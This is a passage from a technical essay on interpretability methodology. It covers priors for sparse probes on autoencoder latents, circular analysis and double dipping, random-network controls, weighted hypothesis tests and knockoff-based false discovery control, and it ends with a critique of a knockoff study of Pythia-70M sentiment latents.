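| Real scores shuffled among latents that fire about equally often | Whether the labels contain useful information, beyond the effect of unequal factors |
| Real scores inverted | How much a misleading prior costs |
| Word overlap between label and task | Whether the language model's judgment adds to simple matching |

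The shuffled scores are the most important control. Shuffling changes only which latent gets which score, so any advantage of the real scores must come from how they are matched to latents. Each set of scores should be tested with a fixed trust exponent, with an exponent chosen by cross-validation, and with the Bayesian method of Skinner and colleagues, because these approaches gave different results in simulations. A dense logistic regression on the raw activations would show how much accuracy the sparse probes lose.

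AUC on fresh and shifted texts would measure prediction, but not whether the probe had selected the right latents. To test selection, the researchers could choose a few latents and generate artificial labels from their real activations. The support would then be known, and the latents would keep their natural correlations. Someone who had seen only the texts and the artificial labels would have to write the task description, because if it were based on the chosen latents' own labels, the language model would score those latents highly by construction. Another option, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest, is to probe models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features.

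If language models' judgments are useful, the real scores should beat both the equal and the shuffled ones at around 100 labeled examples, and their advantage should shrink as labeled examples become plentiful. If real scores help at a fixed exponent but not at a learned one, the problem is in the method for learning the exponent. If real and shuffled scores do equally well, the feature labels contain little usable information about relevance, however well they predict activations. If the effect varies between tasks as much as it did in the pruning test, 113 independent tasks would be enough to estimate its average to within about 0.013 AUC. The real estimate would be somewhat less precise, because many of the tasks are variants of one another.

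## When a prior taken from the model under study is circular

In the experiment outlined above, researchers would write the latents' labels from general text and finalise all the scores before fitting any probe. This prevents label reuse, in which researchers use the same concept labels to build the prior and then to fit or score the probe. It does not prevent model reuse, in which the prior and the evidence said to confirm it both come from the model under study. For example, a researcher might score latents by the model's gradients and then cite ablations in the same model as proof that the scores were right.

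### Label reuse in pure noise

Suppose a researcher has 100 labelled examples and 1,000 features that are pure noise. In this sample, a typical feature's correlation with the label y is about 0.1 in absolute value, but the ten strongest average about 0.29. The researcher flips the sign of any of these ten features that correlate negatively with y, then sums all ten.

Because each of the ten leans towards y in this sample, they also lean towards one another, with a correlation of about 0.29² = 0.084 per pair. If each feature has variance 1, the sum has variance 10 + 90 × 0.084 = 17.6, since ten features make 90 ordered pairs. The correlation between the sum and y is then

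10 × 0.29/√17.6 = 0.69

The sum appears to explain almost half of the variation in y, but its correlation with y in new examples would average zero.

Cross-validation exposes the illusion only if the selection happens inside it. The table shows roughly what to expect with five folds of 20 examples.

| Examples used to choose the ten features | Correlation in the training examples | Correlation in the held-out examples |
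|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Only the 80 training examples in each fold | 0.74 | 0 on average |

If the researcher uses all 100 examples to choose the features, the held-out examples no longer provide an independent test. When the researcher instead chooses ten features afresh in each training fold, the training correlation is even higher, because chance correlations are larger in a smaller sample, but the held-out correlation disappears.

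The same thing happens if the researcher uses the correlations as a prior. Suppose feature j's importance score is |r_j|, its absolute correlation with y, and its penalty weight is w_j = 1/|r_j|. If the features were uncorrelated with one another, the weighted lasso would admit them in decreasing order of |r_j|/w_j = r_j², so the first ten to enter would be the ten with the highest scores. The prior and the probe would agree perfectly, although every feature is noise. The adaptive lasso reuses labels in a similar way. This is fine for fitting, but agreement between its two fits does not confirm either one.

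### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this error double dipping. Kriegeskorte et al. (2009) showed how large its effects can be in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90 per cent accuracy.

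They got equivalent results after replacing the scans with random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement task also fell to chance, so double dipping had created that finding. Accuracy for the kind of object, which double dipping had exaggerated, fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant.

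Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 brain imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion may be small.

Label reuse can also distort claims about features that really are relevant. In one of their simulations, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to test whether those voxels responded more to A than to B. The test wrongly found a difference at the 5 per cent level in 20 of 100 runs. A researcher could make the same mistake with latents that respond equally to French and Spanish. If these latents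 are selected for responding more to French than to English, they will tend to seem more responsive to French than to Spanish on the same texts.

A score computed without the labels avoids this problem, but some scores depend on the labels in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose there are 20 French texts and 80 English ones, and a researcher ranks latents by the average of their two class means. This weights the languages equally, but the French mean is noisier because it comes from fewer texts. For an irrelevant latent whose activations vary equally in both classes, the noise in this average has a correlation of 0.6 with the noise in the French mean minus the English mean. Irrelevant latents that rank high will therefore tend to seem more active on French texts. Averaging over all 100 texts instead brings the correlation to zero.

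Every step that uses the labels belongs inside the training folds, including choosing candidate latents by their difference in means, tuning the trust exponent and showing labelled texts to the language model that writes the descriptions. Rewriting the scoring prompt after checking the probe's accuracy also reuses the labels. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts that all lead to a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and tests each on 200 texts. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would look about 5 points better than it is. If the prompts were all tested on the same texts, their errors would be partly correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

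### Why fresh labels do not remove model reuse

Gurnee and colleagues found an apparent neuron for Canada that predicted the names of ice hockey players, which shows why a different remedy is necessary. Suppose a researcher scores neurons by their activations on one list of players, and this neuron ranks first. The researcher then fits a probe to a new list with fresh labels, and the probe selects the same neuron. Because the new players are also mostly Canadian, this result was likely whether or not the neuron represents hockey. Testing the neuron on a list of Swedish players could have shown that it does not.

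A simple model makes the general point. For each feature, let t be the quantity that the researcher wants to know, such as how strongly the feature represents hockey. Let b be an error that the prior and the confirming measurement share, and let e and e′ be separate sampling errors of equal variance:

prior score = t + b + e

confirming measurement = t + b + e′

If these parts are uncorrelated and T, B and E are the variances of t, b and e, the correlation between the two measurements is

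(T + B)/(T + B + E)

Suppose that T = 0, so neither measurement contains any information about differences in t. With B = E = 1, their correlation is 0.5. Using ten times as many examples for each measurement would reduce E to 0.1 and raise the correlation to 0.91. The agreement would look more convincing because the extra data reduce e and e′ but leave b unchanged.

Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence when the measurements are informative. Suppose one feature in 100 is relevant, and a check flags 80 per cent of relevant features and 10 per cent of irrelevant ones. A flagged feature has a 7.5 per cent chance of being relevant. If a second check is equally good and makes independent errors, a feature flagged by both has a 39 per cent chance. If the second check makes exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 7.5 per cent.

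Evidence about a model has to come from that model, so using the model for both the prior and a later measurement isn't an error in itself. The value of the later measurement depends on which mistakes in the prior it could have revealed.

### Gradient scores confirmed by ablation

Let m be some measure of the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and let a_j be the activation of latent j. A common gradient score multiplies the activation by the slope of the output:

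a_j · ∂m/∂a_j ≈ m(a) − m(a with a_j set to 0)

The right-hand side is the effect of ablating the latent, so the score is a quick estimate of that effect, and the two should often agree on the same prompts. They can still disagree if the output does not change at a steady rate with the activation. For example, if the output rises with the activation and then levels off, a strongly active latent has a slope of zero and so a score of zero, but removing it may change the output a lot.

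Ablating a latent can't show that a researcher has mislabelled it. If a latent responds to question marks but is labelled "requests for help", both its gradient and its ablation effect can be large. Agreement between the two also doesn't depend on training, because the gradient approximates the effect of small changes in any smooth network, including one with random weights.

Changing the prompts may be a weak test too. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used gradient-based methods to find circuits, sets of connections that supposedly explain a behavior, in GPT-2 small. The behavior was choosing the correct name of two to complete a sentence. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, taking every option from published software, and translated each circuit into a claim about its size and which layers mattered most. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a claim.

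Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73.2 per cent of the time. Early layers came out as most important in 48 per cent of cases and late layers in 44 per cent. Disagreement was 73.1 per cent between combinations that used the same sample of prompts, and 59.4 per cent between those that used the same measure of the circuit's performance. The measure was the most influential of the seven choices, so repeating an analysis on new prompts with the same measure leaves that choice untested.

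The circuits still carried some information, since claims about the main layers differed in 27 per cent of pairs of the same size, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The study covers only one model and one task, and it concerns circuits rather than single latents, but it gives some reason to test a gradient score with a different output measure as well as with new prompts.

### Activation size

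A researcher might give higher scores to latents that fire more strongly, on the theory that the model puts more weight on them. A lasso probe will then tend to select the high-scoring latents even if the theory is wrong, because larger activations have the same effect as a lower penalty factor. If z is the inner product of a unit-norm feature with y, a latent with values c times as large enters the probe when |z| exceeds λw/c, where λ is the penalty strength and w is the latent's penalty factor.

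Take 100 examples, noise latents, a label vector of unit norm and λ = 0.3, and consider one latent at a time.

| Latent | Penalty factor | Threshold for \|z\| | Share of noise latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary size | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Three times as large | 1 | 0.1 | 32% |
| Three times as large | 1/3, from the prior | 0.033 | 74% |

The probe would favour large latents even with equal penalty factors and random labels, so its selections could hardly contradict a prior based on size. Putting all the latents on a common scale before fitting the probe removes this bias, and the labels can then be used to test whether large latents are better predictors.

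Ablation has a similar problem. Zeroing a latent moves the model's activations by an amount proportional to the latent's value, and a larger move usually changes the output more, whatever the latent represents. A researcher can check for this by moving the activations equally far in a random direction. If that changes the output as much as ablating the latent does, the ablation result is no evidence that the latent's direction matters more than a random one.

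### Dictionaries trained on the same activations

Another way to support a latent is to train a second SAE on the same model from a different random starting point and look for a match. A missing match can contradict the claim that the training method reliably produces the latent. Even if there is a match, it doesn't show that the network uses the latent, because the SAEs' shared objective may favor that latent for reasons unrelated to the network's computation.

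*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It paired each SAE's latents one-to-one with the reference's, and counted a pair as a strict match only if the two latents had very similar directions. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, strict matches rose from 2 per cent of latents with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet probes that used a single latent were about equally accurate at every data size. Two SAEs can therefore support equally good probes even when most of their latents have no strict match.

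They also prove that SAEs trained on a random part of the data and on all of it converge to the same latents as the data grow. The theorem assumes that both use the same objective, that training succeeds, and that only one set of latents is optimal. None of these conditions concerns how the network uses its activations. If the objective favours a misleading set of latents, more data will make both SAEs converge to that set. Feature absorption is a likely example, because the same sparsity penalty would also favour merging the letter S into a second SAE's latent for "short".

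A latent without a match isn't necessarily an accident either. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that different SAEs can divide the same group of directions differently. The unmatched latents in such a group tend to carry little predictive information, but the group itself recurs.

Jedryszek and Crook tested whether agreement between SAEs could help find interpretable latents in their protein model. They matched each latent with its counterparts in two other SAEs and called it stable if the average similarity was at least 0.5. Of the 141 latents they had tested with a language model judge, 17 were stable. Nine of these passed the judge's test, compared with 8 of the 124 unstable latents. This looks like good evidence that stability identifies meaningful latents.

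However, stability favoured latents tied to particular amino acids, a property the judge also relied on. Among the latents that best matched known concepts, 56 per cent of those for amino acids recurred across SAEs, compared with about 15 per cent of those for protein structure or function. The stability filter also discarded four of the five latents the researchers had linked to specific functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc. A simpler filter, which kept latents that fired mostly on one amino acid, found 14 of the 17 latents that passed the judge's test and kept four of the five functional ones. Jedryszek and Crook thought of this filter after seeing results on the same latents, so it needs a fresh test. Still, the comparison shows that two apparently separate checks can share a bias.

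Varying the SAE's objective would be more informative than varying only its initialization. A latent that recurs in SAEs trained with different sparsity penalties is less likely to be an artifact of one particular penalty.

### Self-descriptions and privileged access

There is a good argument for using the model under study as a source of knowledge. It already processes a latent's direction in its normal computation, whereas an outside language model has to infer what the latent does from examples. The model under study might therefore describe the latent more accurately, and rejecting its descriptions as circular would discard useful information.

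Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several language models to describe latents from SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received a latent's direction in place of a word and learned to reproduce the latent's existing automated label. To score a description, they had another model use it to predict where the latent would fire in new texts, then correlated the predictions with the true activations. They repeated the test on whole activations, which no model had learned to describe.

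The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100. Models whose activations had a different format from the target's needed a projection, a learned matrix that converts one format into the other.

| Source of the description | SAE latents | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, describing itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection starting from random values | 39.5 | 12.6 |
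| Llama-3.1-70B, projection trained in advance | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training latent | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Existing automated label | 43.3 | not available |

Llama-3.1-8B described itself better than Qwen3-8B described it, and its descriptions were slightly better than the labels it had learned from. Llama-3-8B did about equally well. So did the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on SAE latents once it had a good projection, though it remained well behind on whole activations. For latents, the advantage seems to come largely from having activations in a similar format rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also suggest that explanations are better when the two models' activations are more similar.

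The stronger evidence for self-access comes from interventions. Li and colleagues replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations on one factual sentence with those from another, and recorded whether and how the answer changed. After training on such cases, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In another test, they removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behavior exactly in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

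These tests did contradict the self-descriptions before training. Untrained Qwen3-8B was exactly right only 5 per cent of the time on replaced activations and 9 per cent on hints. In the hint test it predicted a change in 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had arranged for about half the answers to change. Self-descriptions from an untrained model would therefore make a poor prior about what affects its output.

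The experiments did not ask the trained models to score latents for relevance or use such scores in a probe. The training labels came from other interpretability methods, so an explainer can learn those methods' mistakes. If a researcher then checks its descriptions against labels from the same methods, the mistakes will count as successes. Testing whether a description predicts activations in new texts is a better check because it compares the description with what the latent does. Li and colleagues recommend checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

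### When held-out accuracy is enough

The source of the prior doesn't matter if the only goal is to predict the label. A probe that makes fewer errors when detecting French in new texts is better for that purpose, whether its prior came from gradients, self-descriptions or a random number generator. Suppose probes with and without the prior disagree on 50 of 1,000 test texts, and the probe with the prior is right on 35 of those 50. If the two were equally accurate, the expected number would be 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the result is good evidence that the prior improved prediction.

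This argument requires test labels that were not used to build or tune the prior, and test texts that resemble the ones the probe will be used on. A probe that relies on the neuron for Canada could do very well on a test set of Canadian hockey players and badly on Swedish players.

The results for random neurons showed that held-out accuracy also can't establish which features encode the concept. To report the selected features as a finding about the network, a researcher needs controls that could show the finding is false.

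### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test how well a probe can learn random labels. In their version, every word keeps the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

A related check for label reuse is to shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole analysis, including the construction of the prior. In the noise example, shuffled labels would again give a correlation of about 0.7, which would reveal the error. Shuffling only before the final fit would not reveal it, because the prior would still come from the original labels.

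Random labels also expose the mechanical bias toward large latents, since the probe would select them on shuffled labels too. But they can't expose the error with the neuron for Canada. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection to everything else, including nationality, so the neuron would predict the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, just as a real hockey neuron would.

### Random networks

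To find out whether a result depends on what the network has learned, a researcher can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
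- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- a model with random weights but the original embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used the descriptions to judge whether the latent had fired on marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower relative to the trained ones. An earlier study that Heap and colleagues cite also found a clear difference between trained and random models with one layer.

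The examples help explain the result. In one random network, a latent in the twelfth layer fired on the word "small", and the language model described it as being about size. Another fired on "tasks". Although the weights were random, the same word still produced a similar pattern each time, which the control prevented.

Heap and colleagues give a mathematical reason why random layers could preserve such patterns. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of which words or properties are present and the dictionary D turns that list into activations. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the dictionary to WD but leaves z the same, so an SAE may be able to recover z. Their toy experiments suggest that random networks with nonlinear layers can even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

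When a prior is based on automated labels, a convincing description can therefore come from the text alone. A language model would probably give the random network's latent for "small" a high score for a concept about size, and a probe might then select that latent and predict well on fresh texts. The prior would have correctly picked out a predictive latent, but neither it nor the probe would show that the network had learned anything about size.

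Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while latents in random models mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, so Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The study tested one family of models and relied mainly on one model as the judge.

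*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain activity that seemed to predict emotional situations. They had deliberately left out the correction for testing many voxels at once. The paper reports a similar demonstration in which 300 film reviews are passed through a version of BERT with random weights. Many activation components correlate with review sentiment at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and a probe predicts sentiment better than chance.

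According to the paper, the individual correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple tests. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. A probe can do well on a random network because the activations still contain information about the words, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The paper reports that comparing probe results with those from random networks removes some false discoveries and substantially reduces other effects.

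A researcher could run this test by repeating the analysis on 19 random networks. If the trained network had no more relevant information than the random ones, it would score highest of the 20 only 5 per cent of the time. Each repeat has to include every step, from training the SAE to writing the labels and fitting the probe, so that the random networks go through the same procedure as the trained one.

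The right comparison also depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to randomising all the weights:

- Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- Using partly trained versions of the model shows when the result appears during training.
- Rotating the activations at random preserves everything that an unrestricted linear probe could decode but mixes up the individual neurons. If a sparse probe works equally well after the rotation, there is little reason to think that the original neurons were special.

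In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) similarly recommends building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing new claims against it. He calls an analysis "circular" if it presents existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. For a text probe, a natural benchmark is a classifier whose only input is which words occur. If adding a latent doesn't improve that classifier, we may learn from the latent's selection only which words signal the concept.

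### Interventions that the prior did not use

Random networks can show that a result depends on training, but not that the network uses a feature as a researcher claims. Showing how the network uses a feature requires an intervention, preferably one whose result the prior did not already estimate. If the prior comes from gradients of the probability of one answer, the researcher could write down in advance how strengthening the latent should change the model's answers to a different kind of question. The researcher could then compare the effect with that of strengthening low-scoring latents that fire about as often and as strongly. The prediction could fail even if the original gradients were perfectly accurate.

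Chanin and colleagues' second ablation of the latent for "short" is a good example, because it left the S direction in place. If the first ablation had impaired letter naming only because the model lost information about the word, the second should have impaired it too, but it had no significant effect.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behavior, so removing one may change nothing. Ablating either of the two identical French latents alone could leave the output intact even if the model relies on French. The researcher would have to ablate both together and compare the result with ablating pairs of unrelated latents.

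## Whether the selected features can carry an error guarantee

A probe can predict well even if most of the features it selects are irrelevant. In the simulations by Skinner and colleagues, almost four-fifths of the features the lasso selected were irrelevant. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) notes that good estimates do not necessarily come with a valid measure of uncertainty.

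Anyone who reports selected features as a finding would like to limit the false share. The usual target is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected value of

(irrelevant features selected) / (all features selected)

where the ratio counts as zero if the method selects nothing. The expectation is an average over many repetitions of the study, and it describes the whole set. Miller and Breheny (2019), in *Feature-specific inference for penalized regression using local false discovery rates*, give the example of two selected features with a 1 and a 39 per cent chance of being irrelevant. Together they have an FDR of 20 per cent.

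Weighted tests and knockoffs can guarantee that the error rate stays under its limit even when the prior is unreliable. A bad prior can still reduce their power, which is the chance of selecting a relevant feature.

### Weighted tests

A p-value is the probability that an irrelevant feature would show evidence at least as strong as that observed. If 1,000 features were all irrelevant, selecting those with p-values below 0.05 would give about 50 false selections. The Bonferroni correction lowers the cutoff to 0.05/1,000, which keeps the chance of even one false selection at or below 5 per cent.

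Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, let the cutoff depend on prior knowledge. With m features and an error level of α, the researcher gives feature j a test weight u_j and selects it if

p_j ≤ u_j · α/m

A higher test weight makes a feature easier to select, so it works in the opposite direction to a penalty factor. The weights must average 1, and the researcher must fix them before seeing the p-values.

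In this version, an irrelevant feature with weight u_j passes its cutoff with probability at most u_jα/m. The weights of all the features add up to m, so these probabilities add up to at most α over the irrelevant ones. The chance of a false selection is therefore at most α, even if the prior favours only irrelevant features.

The table shows the effect for 1,000 features and α = 0.05. The z value is the feature's evidence in standard errors, and the last column gives the power to detect a relevant feature whose z value averages 4.

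| Test weight | Two-sided cutoff for z | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | 48% |
| 5 | 3.66 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 4.21 | 41% |

If 889 features have a weight of 0.5, the other 111 can have a weight of 5 within the budget. A relevant feature gains 15 percentage points of power if it is among the 111 and loses 6 if it isn't. Weighting therefore increases power on average if the chance that the 111 include the relevant feature is above about 29 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a random group of that size.

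Wrong guesses lose less power when the extra weight goes to fewer features. If ten features get a weight of 9.2 and the rest get 0.92, the power is 69 per cent for a relevant feature in the favoured group and 47 per cent for one outside it. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, prove that correct guesses gain more power than wrong ones lose when the favoured group is small enough. They also derive the weights that would maximise average power if the researcher knew every effect size. These weights are highest for features with moderate effects, because very strong features pass anyway and very weak ones rarely pass. A language model's relevance score is therefore not quite the right weight.

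The weights have to be independent of the p-values. Suppose a researcher reuses the labels by computing the p-values first, then giving a weight of 1,000 to the smallest and 0 to the others. The weights still average 1, but the cutoff for that feature is now 0.05, and the smallest of 1,000 p-values is almost certain to be below 0.05 even if every feature is irrelevant.

Genovese and colleagues also prove that a weighted procedure controls the FDR. It divides each p-value by its weight, sorts the results, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most αi/m, and selects the features with the i smallest results. Their proof assumes independent p-values, and *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) reports an extension to a form of positive dependence. Latents that split a concept between them may violate both assumptions, neither of which the weighted Bonferroni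 rule requires.

Testing each feature separately usually shows only whether it predicts the concept by itself. In a probe for football and baseball, the general sports latent would count as a correct discovery, although it is outside the support. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, applies tests of this kind to about 10,000 SAE latents, treating all latents equally and limiting the probability of making k or more false selections. The method can work with several hundred texts. It aims to find how groups of texts differ, such as survey answers from people who did or did not receive some information, so it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the selected latents.

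### Knockoffs

A sparse probe is supposed to find features that add information about the label beyond what the other features provide, but valid p-values for testing this are hard to get when there are about as many features as examples. Knockoffs avoid p-values by comparing each feature with a synthetic copy of itself. *Knockoffs with Side Information* (Ren and Candès, 2020) describes the basic method before adding prior knowledge to it. The method counts a feature as irrelevant if it carries no information about the label once all the other features are known. In a linear model, these are normally the features whose true coefficients are zero.

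1. The researcher generates a copy of every feature without using the labels. Swapping a feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged, so a copy has the same correlations with the other features as its original does.
2. The researcher fits one model, such as a lasso, to the features and copies together.
3. Each feature gets the statistic W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|, where b_j is its coefficient and b̃_j is its copy's coefficient.
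4. For a target FDR of q, the threshold τ is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / max(1, number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

and the method selects every feature with W_j ≥ τ.

An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its copy, so its W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of irrelevant features above t should therefore be close to the number below −t. The researcher can't count the irrelevant features separately, but counting all the features below −t tends to overestimate the number of irrelevant features above t. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee hold in finite samples.

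That extra 1 also means the method selects either no features or at least 1/q of them, which is ten at q = 0.1. If only three latents are relevant to a concept, the method will usually select nothing, however strong the evidence for them.

### Knockoffs with a prior

The basic method in effect starts with all the features and discards them one at a time, from the smallest |W_j| upwards, until the estimated FDR among the rest falls to q. Ren and Candès let prior knowledge change the order. At each step, the choice of the next feature to discard can depend on the prior, every |W_j|, and the signs of W_j for the features already discarded, but not the signs for those that remain.

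Take q = 0.2 and twelve features with W values of 5.1, 4.4, 3.9, 3.0, 2.7, 2.2, −1.9, 1.5, 1.2, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.3.

| Order of giving up | What happens | Features selected |
|---|---|---|
| By \|W_j\| alone | The estimate reaches 1/6 after the six smallest | 6 |
| Prior ranks the feature at −1.9 below those at 1.5 and 1.2 | The estimate reaches 1/8 after four | 8 |
| Prior wrongly ranks the features at 5.1 and 4.4 last | The estimate never falls below 1/4 | 0 |

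The useful prior adds two discoveries and the bad prior loses all six. But neither can raise the FDR above 20 per cent, because the signs of the remaining irrelevant features are fair coin flips regardless of the order. As Ren and Candès write, "Wrong models do not hurt FDR control!" A Bayesian inclusion probability lacks this protection because its validity depends on the prior.

Their method also learns how much weight to give the prior. As it discards features, it fits a model, such as a random forest, that predicts whether W_j is positive from |W_j| and the prior. If the prior doesn't help predict the signs, the order in which features are discarded should depend mostly on |W_j|. In one simulation with 1,000 examples and 1,600 features, the prior was each feature's position on a two-dimensional map. With two of their models, which were too simple to represent the map, the method had about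 the same power as without a prior. Both of their simulations used informative priors, so they do not show how much power the method would lose with a misleading one.

The guarantee requires the signs of irrelevant features to remain independent fair coin flips given the prior, a condition that *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (2024) restates. Scores based on each feature's correlation with the same labels would violate it. An irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with the labels tends to have a positive W_j, so these scores would keep chance findings among the candidates until the end. Descriptions of latents can also violate the condition if they were written from the texts used in the test. Such descriptions contain information about the original feature but not about its copy, a problem that descriptions written from other texts avoid.

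Ren and Candès applied the method to genetic data from 4,913 people, 1,917 of whom had Crohn's disease. The prior came from studies of the disease in East Asia and Belgium. At q = 0.1, the method found an average of 33.3 genetic variants over 50 sets of copies, compared with 22.8 in an earlier knockoff analysis without a prior. For two cholesterol measures, the averages rose from 8 to 12.5 and from 9.8 to 18.3.

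These analyses left out the extra 1 in the numerator, which weakens the guarantee. It then limits the expected ratio of false selections to (all selections + 1/q) to at most q. With 12.5 selections and q = 0.1, that permits roughly 0.1 × (12.5 + 10) = 2.25 false selections, or 18 per cent.

### The study of Pythia-70M

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied basic knockoffs, without a prior, to an SAE with 32,768 latents for one middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative, through the model and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of these. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 per cent of highly active latents encode information relevant to sentiment and that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations.

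The choice of the 512 latents didn't use the sentiment labels, so it involved no label reuse, but it did change which latents count as relevant. A latent is relevant if it adds information given the other 511, and the filter removed more than 32,000 others. If a rare latent for "awful" was among those removed, a common latent that tends to fire alongside it could be a correct discovery among the 512, even if it would add nothing to a probe with access to the full dictionary.

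A more serious problem is that Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution with the latents' estimated covariances, although SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. A latent that equals 1 on 5 per cent of sentences and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A Gaussian variable with that mean and standard deviation is negative 41 per cent of the time and almost never exactly zero. Swapping the latent with its copy would visibly change the distribution of the data, so the theorem does not apply.

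The paper gives activation rates for only the ten top-ranked latents. Seven of these fired on 56 to 74 per cent of sentences, so "mostly zero" may not describe the 512 as a group, though even these seven were each zero on at least a quarter of sentences. The error may be small if the label depends almost linearly on the latents, because the copies match the estimated covariances. One could test this by generating artificial labels from a few known latents and counting the false selections. The abstract states that the method uses a Gaussian approximation, but a list of contributions states that it does not assume normality.

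Nearly identical latents cause a different problem. If two French latents are identical, neither adds information given the other, so both count as irrelevant and a valid method should usually select neither. A close pair can also reduce the power for every other latent. In Enkhbayar's construction, the correlation between a standardised latent and its copy is 1 − s, with the same s for all latents. A single pair of latents with a correlation of 0.98 limits s to about 0.04, so every copy has a correlation of at least 0.96 with its original and the lasso can hardly tell them apart. To handle the same problem in genetics, Ren and Candès grouped the 377,749 variants in the Crohn's data into 71,145 clusters and tested one representative of each.

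Several of the paper's other claims go further than its results:

- It recommends reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the FDR is an average, and a single run can exceed it. Enkhbayar did only one run, with one random set of copies, so it is also unclear how many of the 129 would reappear in another.
- The method limits errors among the selected latents, so it gives no reason to call the other 75 per cent noise. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and at most 180 negative. If irrelevant latents split evenly between the two, there should be at least about 332 − 180 = 152 relevant ones, more than the method selected.
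- The paper reads strongly negative values of W_j as a sign that a latent is misleading. Irrelevant latents produce negative values half the time by design, and the threshold formula relies on this.
- The selected latents had an average W_j 5.4 times the average |W_j| of the rest. But the method selected them for having a high W_j, and picking the top quarter of purely Gaussian noise would already give a ratio of about 2.

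The classifier labelled 77.4 per cent of its training sentences correctly. In the text, Enkhbayar attributes this accuracy to a fit on all 512 latents and their copies, but in a caption to a fit on the selected latents only. Least squares without a penalty, given 1,024 inputs, would correctly fit about 72 per cent of 4,096 random training labels. Enkhbayar's lasso penalty would lower that figure, but training accuracy is still poor evidence that the latents encode sentiment.

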